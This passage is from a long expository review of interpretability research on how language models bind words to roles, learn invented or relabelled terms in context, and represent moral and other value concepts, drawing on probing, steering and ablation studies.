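| Number of patterns (100 tokens) | 2: 5% | 10: 95% |
| Tokens restricted to one role | all: about 0% | none: 98% |

With very few examples, the networks memorised them and failed on new prompts. The last row is more informative because its networks did well on new prompts of the kind they had trained on. When half of the tokens occurred only as A and the other half only as B, a network could succeed by remembering which tokens were A and which were B. Li and Webb tested for this by swapping the two sets at test time. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens then failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

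A word like "good" has close to a single role, since people nearly always use it to approve of something. Training on ordinary text should therefore push a network towards storing that role rather than working it out from each prompt. But ordinary text also has an enormous vocabulary, and in these experiments a larger vocabulary favoured the more flexible solution, working roles out from the prompt. Experiments on small networks trained on two patterns can't show which influence is stronger in a large language model.

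More training can change the solution too. With 50 tokens, the network first relied on statistics about particular tokens, and its flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps as it took to become accurate. A much smaller network, with two layers instead of twelve, took longer to become accurate but had a flip rate of 96.2% as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

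They found a similar pattern in a second task, which requires binding each name to an attribute. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to answer "tall". They replaced the network's internal tag for the first pair with its tag for the second, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer switched to the other person's attribute. It switched 100% of the time when any token could be a name or an attribute, and 44% of the time when each token was always one or the other. With only five tokens in the vocabulary the rate was 23%, and with larger vocabularies it was at or near 100%. Pretrained models seem to use tags of this kind as well.

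The type of network mattered less than the data. A multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler design with no attention heads, also reached a flip rate of 100% on both tasks, though on the pattern task it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer to reach full accuracy. Li and Webb drew their test prompts from the training vocabulary, and a network may treat all its familiar symbols as interchangeable but still fail on a new one. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), who proved in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* that multilayer perceptrons cannot learn such tasks for symbols absent from their training data, while transformers can if the data is large and varied enough. They also proved that large transformers of the standard design cannot learn to repeat a symbol that never occurred in training,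 even when that is the whole task.

### Ordinary training and the pull of stored meaning

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) looked for the same ability in ordinary language models. They used versions of BERT, a model from 2018, saved at different stages of training. They gave these models sentences of the form "The dog is happy", with random vectors in place of the noun and the adjective, and tested whether a probe could tell from the activations which vector stood for the noun. Early in training it often could, because the sentence makes the answer obvious. By the end of training, its accuracy had dropped to chance. As the embeddings came to store each word's part of speech, the models stopped inferring it from the sentence.

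The result suggests that ordinary training can weaken the ability to learn a symbol's meaning from context, which constant reshuffling preserves. It does not mean that a model can't learn "tove" from a prompt. A current model reads an invented word as a string of familiar tokens, so the word is less foreign to it than a random vector. In small networks trained on an artificial version of the task, Anand and colleagues preserved the ability by periodically resetting the embeddings. When they stopped the resets partway through training, the network relied on stored meaning for common tokens and on context for rare ones.

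Names also affect much larger models. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, cite tests in which changes that preserve a program's meaning, such as renaming its variables, lowered language models' performance on coding tasks by up to 70%. As an earlier remedy, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2024), in *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, gave each interchangeable symbol an embedding with one part shared by all such symbols and one random part. Işık and Li avoid the randomness with a transformer that processes one copy of the input for each interchangeable symbol. In each copy, that symbol appears as itself and the others appear as identical placeholders. The network then merges the copies. They proved that renaming the symbols in the input changes the output only by the same renaming.

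### A small value vocabulary

Suppose such a network treats "tove" and "blick" as interchangeable symbols and has to name the good one. The proof implies that if it answers "tove", it must answer "blick" when someone swaps the two words throughout the prompt. Its choice can depend on how the prompt arranges the words, such as which comes first, but not on the words themselves.

The letters in these experiments stood for rotations, reflections or nothing in particular, but value words can form the same kind of structure. Suppose a prompt states that dranning a tove act is tove, dranning a blick act is blick, sporling a tove act is blick, and sporling a blick act is tove. These claims are plausible if "dran" means praise, "sporl" means blame and "tove" means good. Dranning an act has the same value as the act itself, much like the identity element of a group, so a reader can distinguish "dran"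 from "sporl" by role. But swapping "tove" and "blick" gives the same four statements in a different order. A network trained on passages like this could probably work out that it is tove to sporl someone for sporling a tove act, which is true whether "tove" means good or bad.

The same network would have no way to determine whether returning a lost purse is tove. Every correct answer in Todd and colleagues' experiments followed from facts in the sequence and the laws of groups, and a letter that had not yet appeared could have stood for anything. The network's training would not make it favour tove acts over blick ones either, because it learned to predict the next token, and it can complete "mk=" with p without preferring p.

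## How do pretrained language models tie a word to a role in the prompt?

Unlike Todd and colleagues' network, a pretrained model already associates "key" with locks and "good" with approval. It must also keep track of what one particular prompt says about a key or a good act. Researchers call this binding. Here is a short prompt that requires it:

> Box A holds a coin and box B holds a key. What does box B hold?

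The model has to record which item goes with which box as it reads, because the pairing is new and so isn't stored in the weights. Recording only which words appear in the prompt would not be enough, since the same words would appear if the coin and the key changed places.

### Tags that can trade places

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that models do this with tags called binding IDs. In the box prompt, the model would add one vector to its activations for both "box A" and "coin", and a different vector to those for "box B" and "key". When the question mentions box B, the model would retrieve the item with the same tag, the key.

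Their main experiments used LLaMA 30B and prompts about people instead of boxes. A prompt might state that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. They first replaced the activations for one country with those for a country from another prompt. The model then answered as if the person lived in the new country, so the activations at that word carried both the country and its link to the person. They also changed the signals that mark each word's position in the text, so that the two people traded places. The answers hardly changed, which suggests the model no longer needs a word's position once the word has a tag.

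In the most informative experiment, Feng and Steinhardt swapped the tags. They estimated the average difference between the first tag and the second, then added it to one word's activations and subtracted it from the other's.

| Tags exchanged on | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 100% |
| The countries | 0% | 3% |
| The people | 0% | 1% |
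| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging the tags on the countries alone, or on the people alone, reversed the answers. Exchanging them on both restored the answers, just as a cloakroom attendant who swaps two numbers on both the tickets and the coats can still return every coat to its owner. Random vectors of the same size had no effect. The answers therefore depend on whether two words share a tag, not on which tag they share.

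Tags estimated from one kind of prompt also work in others, but less well. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a task with three people and three countries, where guessing would give 33% accuracy. The model was 88% accurate when they replaced its tags with ones estimated from the same task, 80% with tags from a task about fruit, 71% with tags from one about coloured shapes, and 47% with tags from short biographies. They also found a question-answering task in which the model did not use such tags.

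### Finding the right box in a long list

Two or three pairs are easy to keep apart. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used lists of up to twenty groups and found that models combine three ways of retrieving an answer. For the question "What does box B hold?", they would work like this:

- The positional mechanism finds where box B comes in the list, which is second, and returns the second item.
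- The lexical mechanism uses the name "box B" and returns the item from the group that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model obtained earlier in its calculation, and returns the word it points to.

A model might need a pointer to the answer for a question like "Which box holds the key?" because these models can only use information from earlier in the text. When the model processes "box B", it has not yet reached "key", so its activations at "box B" can't record that this box holds the key.

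To tell the mechanisms apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations between two prompts in which each mechanism would give a different answer. Their example concerns people and food, but boxes work too:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1st group | Box A: coin | Box B: coin |
| 2nd group | Box B: key | Box A: ring |
| 3rd group | Box C: ring | Box C: key |
| 4th group | Box D: map | Box D: map |
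| Question | What does box D hold? | What does box A hold? |

The model would normally answer "map" to the first prompt. Suppose we copy the activations at the last token of the second prompt into the first. If they carry a position, the model will answer "key", the item in the second group. If they carry the name "box A", it will answer "coin", and if they carry a pointer to the ring, it will answer "ring".

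With twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers came from groups near the right position. The models relied more on the other two mechanisms for these middle groups. The lexical mechanism dominated when the question asked for the last word of a group, and the reflexive mechanism when it asked for the first.

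Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested two of the models on all ten of their tasks. They also predicted one small model's answers with a formula that combined the three mechanisms. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the formula scored about 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely.

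They then added filler sentences between the groups. As the prompt grew to about 10,000 tokens, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise, especially for groups early in the list. If definitions behave like these lists, a model using a long glossary of invented value words could retrieve the entry next to the right one. Writers tend to define opposites side by side, so the entry next to "tove" might well be its opposite, "blick".

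### Roles without particular words

In the box prompt, the model only has to remember pairs. It needs something more abstract for the ABA pattern from Li and Webb's experiments. After "fig oak fig, elm ash elm, yew bay", the next word is "yew", although neither "yew" nor "bay" has occurred in an earlier group. Llama 3 70B solved 95% of such problems when Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested it with randomly chosen words. They traced the solution to three groups of attention heads:

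1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within a group and mark the last one as a repeat of the first (role A) or of the second (role B).
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the complete groups to predict which role comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that has this role in the incomplete group.

To identify the heads in the first two stages, they used pairs of prompts like "fig oak fig" and "oak fig fig". Both end in "fig", but it has role A in one and role B in the other, so copying activations between them can change the role without changing the word. Copying the outputs of certain heads moved the model's prediction towards the answer that was right under the other pattern. For the retrieval heads, they kept the pattern the same and swapped the words in the incomplete group. Finally, when they disabled the most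 important heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they started with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to disable nearly all of them to get the same effect.

This is strong evidence about how one model performs one simple task. Li and Webb's small networks developed the first kind of head but applied the pattern in a different way, so the last two stages are not the only way to do this.

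In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for separate roles in ordinary sentences, logic, arithmetic and code. If a model only added the vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", it would represent "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" identically. McCoy and colleagues instead multiply each word's vector by a vector for its role before adding. For example, let "cats" be 3 and "dogs" be 5, and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role be (0, 1). If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (3, 0) + (0, 5) = (3, 5), while "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 3).

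They fitted a more general version of this formula to seven language models and found that it closely approximated the models' own activations. When they edited the activations for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. The formula also worked for combinations of word and role that were missing from the data they fitted it to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. The models therefore seem to represent words and roles separately enough to combine them in new ways.

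### Places in a picture

A role can also come from an image. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed models three coloured squares in a row and asked for the colour of the square on a given side of another. As in the box experiments, they copied the last token's activations from one run into another with different colours and a different question.

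In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying from any of the first twenty layers of the other run changed nothing. Copying from the next three made the model name the colour in the original picture at the position of the other run's answer. For example, if the other run's answer was the third square, the model named the colour of the third square in the original picture. Only copying from later layers made it name the other run's colour. The model had therefore determined the position before it retrieved the colour.

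Cui and colleagues traced most of this information about position to the vision encoder, the component that converts an image into vectors. The language part of the model added a weaker signal. Strengthening the encoder's signal corrected up to 55% of the models' mistakes on a set of ordinary photographs. In these models, perception supplies a role such as "third from the left", but a square of any colour could fill that role, just as any item could fill a position in a written list.

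### Familiar words with new neighbours

Boxes and coloured squares keep their usual meanings in these tasks. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can give familiar words new relations to one another. They placed sixteen unrelated words, including "apple", "bird" and "milk", on a four-by-four grid and generated text by moving at random from each word to one of its neighbours. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only the resulting list, and it had to predict a neighbour of the last word.

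After about a thousand words, the model gave roughly 90% of its probability to valid neighbours. Its activations had also changed so that, when Park and colleagues averaged them for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the words formed a grid. With a ring-shaped arrangement, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides of the ring in a late one, matching their positions in the prompt. Park and colleagues connect these results with conceptual role theories of meaning, because a word's representation had come to reflect its relations in the prompt.

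The prompt did not always override a word's stored meaning, however. When the days of the week were put in a new order around a ring, the usual order still dominated the plot, and the new one appeared only in less prominent dimensions. The model nevertheless learned to predict the new neighbours well.

Arditi (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit is a pair of attention heads that finds the last time the current word occurred and copies what came next. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple", which is always a valid step on the grid. Disabling the 32 heads most involved in this copying reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40%, while disabling 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

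The grid in the activations could be a by-product of one half of the circuit, which adds information about the previous word to the current one. On these walks, the previous word is always a neighbour. Arditi gave sixteen words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, which was enough to produce a clear grid. This doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, which adds information about the previous word from the start.

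Two other studies argue that models do more than copy. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 on new five-word walks across a larger grid. Showing the model the same walk once earlier in the prompt made almost no difference to its predictions, which they take as a sign that it was not only copying. But a walk of a thousand steps on a six-by-six grid passes between each pair of neighbours about eight times in each direction, so a model that copied only pairs would also gain very little from one more repetition.

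In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) interleaved walks on a grid and a ring that used the same words. Both shapes appeared in the activations at once, in separate dimensions. Inserting activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours, including pairs that had never occurred together in the ring prompt. But those pairs had presumably occurred in the grid prompt, so the inserted activations could have carried successors that an induction circuit had already found there. The two shapes are harder to explain by this kind of copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the whole structure work side by side, which seems possible, but copying probably accounts for much of the accuracy on these walks.

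Copying word pairs would not solve the "yew bay" problem, because neither word is followed earlier in the prompt by a word that could be the answer. Yang and colleagues also found that a head's importance for inferring the pattern had little to do with how strongly it behaved like an ordinary induction head. Models can therefore use abstract roles when a task requires them, even if the grid walks mostly don't require them.

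### Can a model use the new structure?

A person who had learned the grid could use it to say which word is two places below "apple". Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether language models can do the same by adding a puzzle after the walk. The prompt gave several pairs of words in which the second was two places below the first, then asked the model to complete a new pair. The four open models scored about 40% at best on the four-by-four grid, even though their activations showed the grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so difficulty with the rule does not explain most of the failures.

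The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They struggled after even a small delay, when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a separate reply, although the grid in their activations was just as clear. Lepori and colleagues call such representations largely inert, meaning that the information is present but has little effect on the answer.

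They also tried GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models, all reasoning models from 2025. These did better when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt stated the coordinates. Stronger models have since appeared and may infer the grid more reliably. The models in these tests did much better when a prompt stated a word's relations than when they had to infer them from hundreds of examples of use. The tove passages state these relations, which should make them easier to use.

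### Is this understanding or only tracking?

The tags and roles are mostly, but not completely, free of content. Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of the heads that represent roles still contained some information about the particular words. The lexical mechanism depends on a word's identity but doesn't require its meaning. Stored meaning also affects how a prompt changes a word's representation. *Representational Geometry Reveals How Context Structures Concept Spaces in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same kind of context moves different concepts by different amounts, partly depending on how concrete they are. The pattern was similar enough across six model families that the shifts in one model helped predict those in another.

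Suppose a model reads that people praise tove acts and punish blick ones. It could link "tove" to "praise" with one tag and "blick" to "punish" with another. Swapping the two tags throughout would leave every answer the same, so neither tag can be the positive one. The model could use the tags to answer "What do people do to tove acts?" without representing anything about value.

If understanding is a group of abilities, as Rhee suggests, keeping track of a role is one of them, and several others depend on it. For example, Feng and Steinhardt's prompts describe Bob as living in the capital of Thailand without mentioning Bangkok. The model uses binding to link Bob to Thailand, and stored knowledge to link Thailand to Bangkok. Binding could likewise link "tove" to "praise", whose stored meaning could then supply the approval. In the wholly invented passage, binding links "tove" only to "dran",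 which has no stored meaning.

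## What value concepts does a model hold before it reads the prompt?

What a model can learn by linking "tove" to "praise" is limited by the meaning it has already stored for "praise". People call deeds, meals and sentences good, but know that they are good in different ways. A model might have learned to tell good from bad without learning to distinguish these kinds of goodness. It could then work out that "tove" is favourable, but not whether tove acts are kind, prudent or merely polite. Conversely, a model could recognise that charity and theft are both moral matters, and that forgetting a tent is not, without ranking charity above theft.

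### Finding a concept in the activations

The simplest way to look for a value concept is to compare a model's activations on two sets of sentences, such as descriptions of good acts and of bad ones. A researcher averages the activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers call the resulting vector a direction.

Suppose the activations consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (2, 3) for good acts and (−2, 3) for bad ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. A new sentence with activations (1, 7) is slightly on the good side along this direction, so the direction can serve as a probe.

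To test whether the model uses this information, researchers change the activations. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which might move (1, 7) to (3, 7). Ablation removes the direction, which leaves (0, 7). They can also copy a single attention head's output from one prompt into another, as in the binding experiments, or replace that output with the head's average, which contains nothing specific to the prompt.

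### Good deeds, good grammar and high prices

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about acts that ranged from very bad to very good, and made four versions of each, every one with more grammatical errors than the last. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" ended up as "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". A second set of 68 sentences had correct grammar but mentioned an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a cheap Casio watch or an expensive Patek Philippe on a nurse's wrist.

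People easily distinguished morality from grammar. On a scale from −10 to 10, they rated a sentence about selling fake cancer medication −8.14 for morality and 8.21 for grammar. Across all 68 sentences, the correlation between the two ratings was .05, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

The models' moral ratings closely matched people's, with correlations of about .98 for most models. Their other ratings were less reliable. The table shows how strongly each model's grammar and price ratings correlated with morality, where the correlation should be close to 0, and with the quality they were supposed to measure.

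| Model | Grammar ratings: morality | Grammar ratings: grammar | Price ratings: morality | Price ratings: real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | .39 | .81 | .89 | .15 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .45 | .72 | .73 | .30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .40 | .80 | .14 | .81 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .09 | .96 | .46 | .61 |
| GPT-5.4 | .07 | .96 | .03 | .95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .06 | .98 | .00 | .94 |

Qwen 2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically flawless sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, which people had scored 8.22. The stronger closed models made almost no such mistakes. Some open models, including GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, also distinguished the three kinds of value, so the confusion is not general to language models, or even to open ones.

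The grammar results are more convincing than the price results because people rated the same sentences for grammar, while the price results were compared with retail prices. A model that thought the price question was about the whole scene might reasonably assign a high value to a clean water project, regardless of the donor's shoes. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered as intended, so misunderstanding the question would itself be a weakness of the other models.

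Cho and colleagues then looked inside several open models. They computed a moral direction from 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones, and computed directions for grammar and price in the same way. In one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of .75. For the moral and price directions, the correlation was positive in an early layer but strongly negative (−.80) in a middle layer, which makes it unlikely that the model has one direction for everything good. Models trained only to predict text showed the overlap too, so later training can't be its only cause. Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes partly from people using the word "good" for so many things.

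Subtracting the moral direction once, which removes it, had no reliable effect. Subtracting it twice reverses it. In the two-number example, this turns (1, 7) into (−1, 7), which makes a good act look bad. Reversing the direction made Qwen 2.5 7B's moral ratings less accurate, as expected, but improved its ratings of grammar and price. The correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from .20 to as much as .55. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change.

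Moral information therefore seems to interfere with the model's other judgements of value. It is less clear why reversing this information should help. A complete reversal should also reverse the mistakes, making the model rate sentences about bad acts as more grammatical. Perhaps the model also stores the information elsewhere, and the reversed signal partly cancelled those copies.

### Heads that judge theft and bad manners alike

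A model that completes "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" may give "justified" a higher probability than "wrong". The attention heads behind this difference might respond to moral content, to anything that calls for a judgement, or just to the word "morally". Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tried to separate these possibilities in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

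The researchers began with 73 pairs of phrases that describe a better and a worse act. They ran the worse version through the model with one attention head's output copied from the better version, and measured how far the answer moved from words like "wrong" towards words like "right". They repeated this for every head and chose the ten in each model whose effects were most clearly larger on the moral pairs than on 32 descriptive pairs, about things like the weather. On this evidence alone, an experimenter might have called them moral heads.

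Liga and colleagues instead tested these heads on 227 new pairs. Five people who did not know the study's purpose had rated how much each pair concerned morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. One of the following examples comes from another set, about good and bad luck.

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
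| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a camping trip | Forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
| Description of a thing | The harvest after steady rain | The harvest after severe drought |
| Something that happens to a person | Winning the raffle | Losing the raffle |

A head can have a larger effect on moral pairs than on other pairs simply because every head does. Liga and colleagues therefore compared each head's share of the total effect. If a head moves the answer by 0.2 on a moral pair, where the effects of all heads add up to 1, its share is 20%. If it moves the answer by 0.1 on another pair, where they add up to 0.5, its share is still 20%, although its effect is half as large. Without this correction, 442 of the 512 heads in one small model seemed to respond specially to moral prompts.

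When the prompt ended in "morally", the ten heads had the same share on moral pairs as on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. Without that word, their share on the moral pairs was about 10% smaller. Their share on the harvest and similar things was slightly lower but still about four times that of ten random heads. Without "morally", their share was the same on the raffle pairs as on the pairs about prudence and etiquette.

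The descriptive pairs cover events that are neither morally right nor wrong, such as winning a raffle or having a wet season. A head that detected moral wrongness should have little effect on the model's answers about these events. These heads do affect those answers, so they probably help the model judge whether something is good or bad in general. The original comparison made them look more specialised because its descriptive prompts had different endings and answer words, and because Liga and colleagues had selected the heads on those same pairs.

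The heads still matter for moral judgement. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 23% of the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair when the prompt contained "morally", and 28% for the other kinds of norm. Liga and colleagues also tested the models on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS. Half were acceptable, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half were unacceptable, such as smothering a baby. A typical model scored a random acceptable scenario above a random unacceptable one about 90% of the time, and the worst model did so 73% of the time. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in scores between the two groups by 37 to 39%, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%. Most of the difference remained, so other parts of the models must also contribute.

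A steering experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers computed a direction using only the acceptable and unacceptable versions of the non-moral norm pairs. Adding it made all 14 models judge moral acts more favourably, and it had the same effect on their judgements of things like harvests.

The models could nevertheless identify which pairs were moral. For phrases like "Mocking a crying child is a matter of", 81 to 92% of the time they gave the highest probability to the standard that people had chosen, compared with 20% expected from guessing. They also distinguished driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, mainly a moral matter, from driving off without fastening your own, mainly a matter of prudence. But this information had little influence on the verdict. In eight of the smaller models, researchers removed or exchanged the direction associated with moral words.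 This weakened moral judgements by 2 to 11% in seven of them and affected other judgements less or not at all.

### Care, loyalty and other moral concerns

A model that recognises moral matters might also distinguish among them. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory divides morality into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for these concerns in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenes for each concern (for care, for example, someone mocks a stranger's clothes) and a similar number in which someone only breaks a social convention. For each concern, they subtracted the average activations for the convention-breaking scenes from the average for that concern's scenes.

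In all seven models that had learned only to predict text, all five directions separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with the relevant moral concern from a comparison set. Ordinary text is therefore enough to produce these distinctions, but the separation was modest. In the model with the clearest results, using the best layer for each concern, a post that expressed the concern scored above a comparison post about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance.

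To test whether the directions had a causal effect, Yu and colleagues added or subtracted each one while the models answered a questionnaire about moral values. They used several strengths, up to 20% of the usual size of the activations. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, they found a layer where adding the direction steadily raised the model's score for that concern and subtracting it steadily lowered it. This result was easier to get than the figure suggests, because they searched every layer and needed only one that worked. But the directions came from short scenes and still affected answers to a questionnaire with quite different wording, so they probably capture more than the scenes' vocabulary. These changes lowered accuracy on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points across the eleven models checked.

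This design can't show much about how models represent good and bad, because the scenes on both sides describe people behaving badly. The care direction runs from bad manners to cruelty, not from cruelty to kindness. Yet adding it made models agree more with statements that value care, which suggests that it represents care as a subject rather than a judgment of the act. The study therefore gives evidence that models distinguish moral concerns from conventions and, to some extent, from one another, though loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models.

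These results are compatible with those of Liga and colleagues, because a model can store information about the kind of norm at issue and still use the same heads to evaluate different kinds of norms.

Different moral concerns may also share something specifically moral, but this is less certain. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that probes for different kinds of moral content have a common component about twenty times as large as that of matched non-moral probes. The comparison did not include content that is emotionally charged but not moral, such as losing a raffle, so the common component could reflect emotional charge. The raffle pairs suggest that this is a serious possibility.

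### What the labels contribute

Each of these directions gets its name from the people who sorted the examples. In the two-number example, subtracting the good average from the bad one would give (−4, 0) instead of (4, 0), the opposite direction along the same line. Contrast-consistent search leaves the choice between these two directions open, whereas labelled examples settle it with information from outside the model.

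The labels also determine whether a direction counts as "moral", and mistakes here are harder to notice. Cho and colleagues' good acts included smuggling clean water into a besieged city, and their bad acts included setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami. The two sets differ in both moral value and how pleasant they are to read about, and subtracting averages picks up both differences. Cho and colleagues report further tests in which emotional tone did not explain the link between moral and economic value, but these tests can't rule out explanations they didn't include.

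Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large number of learned features, and found that many features that looked moral were mostly detecting the word "morally". These features responded to moral prompts and not to neutral ones, but they responded almost as strongly to the phrase "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally", and hardly at all to moral phrases without that last word.

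Interventions can provide some evidence about what a direction represents that its label alone cannot. Adding the direction from Liga and colleagues' norm pairs makes words like "right" and "justified" more probable, so one end of the direction is connected to the model's vocabulary of approval. That vocabulary is in turn connected to descriptions of comforting children and greeting hosts. A model can use these stored links when it reads "People praise tove acts", and a prompt that redefines "good" as bad has to overcome them.

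All of these links are between words. Liga and colleagues came closer to testing guidance when they presented the two versions of each pair as options A and B and had the models complete "I choose Option". Neither the prompt nor the answer contained an evaluative word, and a typical model chose the better version about 90% of the time. Removing the ten heads weakened this preference more than removing any of the random sets did, but only in about half of the models. So the parts of a model that produce the word "wrong" may not always be the parts that steer it away from a wrong option. Naming an option is also very different from acting on it.

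## What happens when a prompt gives a value word the opposite meaning?

A language model's weights hold almost no associations for "tove", so a prompt that gives the word a meaning has little to override. But the weights already link "positive" to praise and pleasure. A prompt can oppose those links with examples, such as a list in which every bad review is labeled "positive", or by stating that "positive" now means negative. Most of the detailed evidence concerns prompts that use examples, and much of it comes from models far smaller than the best current ones.

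### Three sets of labels for the same reviews

Suppose a prompt lists some restaurant reviews with labels, then ends with a new review for the model to label. The examples can use any of three sets of labels:

| Review | Natural | Arbitrary | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pasta was burnt and nobody apologised | negative | bar | positive |
| Best birthday dinner we have had in years | positive | foo | negative |
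| We are already planning our next visit | (positive) | (foo) | (negative) |

The last row shows the answer that fits the examples. A right answer with natural labels is little evidence that the model learned from the prompt, because it could ignore the examples and rely on what it already knows. When the labels are arbitrary, the model has to learn from the examples which label goes with which kind of review.

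The reviews consist of familiar words, so the model still needs the stored meanings of those words to tell praise from complaint. For the same reason, swapping "foo" and "bar" produces a different prompt, in which "foo" goes with complaints, unlike swapping "tove" and "blick" in the wholly invented passage.

When a prompt flips the labels, its examples and the labels' stored meaning support opposite answers, so the model's answer shows which influences it more.

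*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues, 2023) compared the three on tasks such as judging sentiment and detecting hate speech, with sixteen examples per label. Flipped prompts were scored against the true labels, so a model that always followed the examples would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 90.3% with natural labels and 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped examples more than three quarters of the time. The largest version of Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, fell to 31%. The GPT-3 models, including one with 175 billion parameters, never fell much below 50%, and the smallest models in the study hardly changed their answers.

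Large models also did almost as well with arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar" as with natural labels, while small ones lost much of their accuracy. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models performed at chance, but the largest did much better.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM models better at learning arbitrary labels but worse at following flipped ones. The smallest model became 9.6 percentage points more accurate with arbitrary labels, but no tuned PaLM model did worse than guessing with flipped ones. Tuning does not always have this second effect, since text-davinci-002, which followed flipped labels well, was also instruction-tuned. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) found similar trouble in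 LLaMA and Falcon models, which usually learned flipped labels significantly less well than natural ones.

### How a model looks up a label

Wei and colleagues were surprised that larger models were better at overriding a label's meaning, since larger models presumably have stronger associations to override. Explaining this result requires looking at how a model uses labelled examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces that calculation in three models with three to four billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B), all of them base models, which have learned only to predict text.

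Their account depends on how an attention head chooses what to copy. The head compares a vector from the current position, called the query, with a vector from each earlier position, called that position's key. The better the match, the more attention the position gets, and the shares of attention always add up to 1. The head then copies another vector, the value, from each position in proportion to its share. ("Value" has nothing to do with good and bad here.)

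Gao and Gao found that each label in the prompt acts as a slot in a small memory. The slot's key records what kind of sentence came before the label, and its value records which label it is. In the flipped prompt above, the first slot would pair the key "complaint" with the value "positive". When the model reaches the new review, it copies the labels from slots whose keys match that kind of review.

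They measured answers by the margin, which is the natural logarithm of the right label's probability minus the natural logarithm of the wrong label's. At a margin of 0, the two labels are equally likely. At 2, the right label is about seven times as likely as the wrong one, and at a negative margin the wrong label is more likely.

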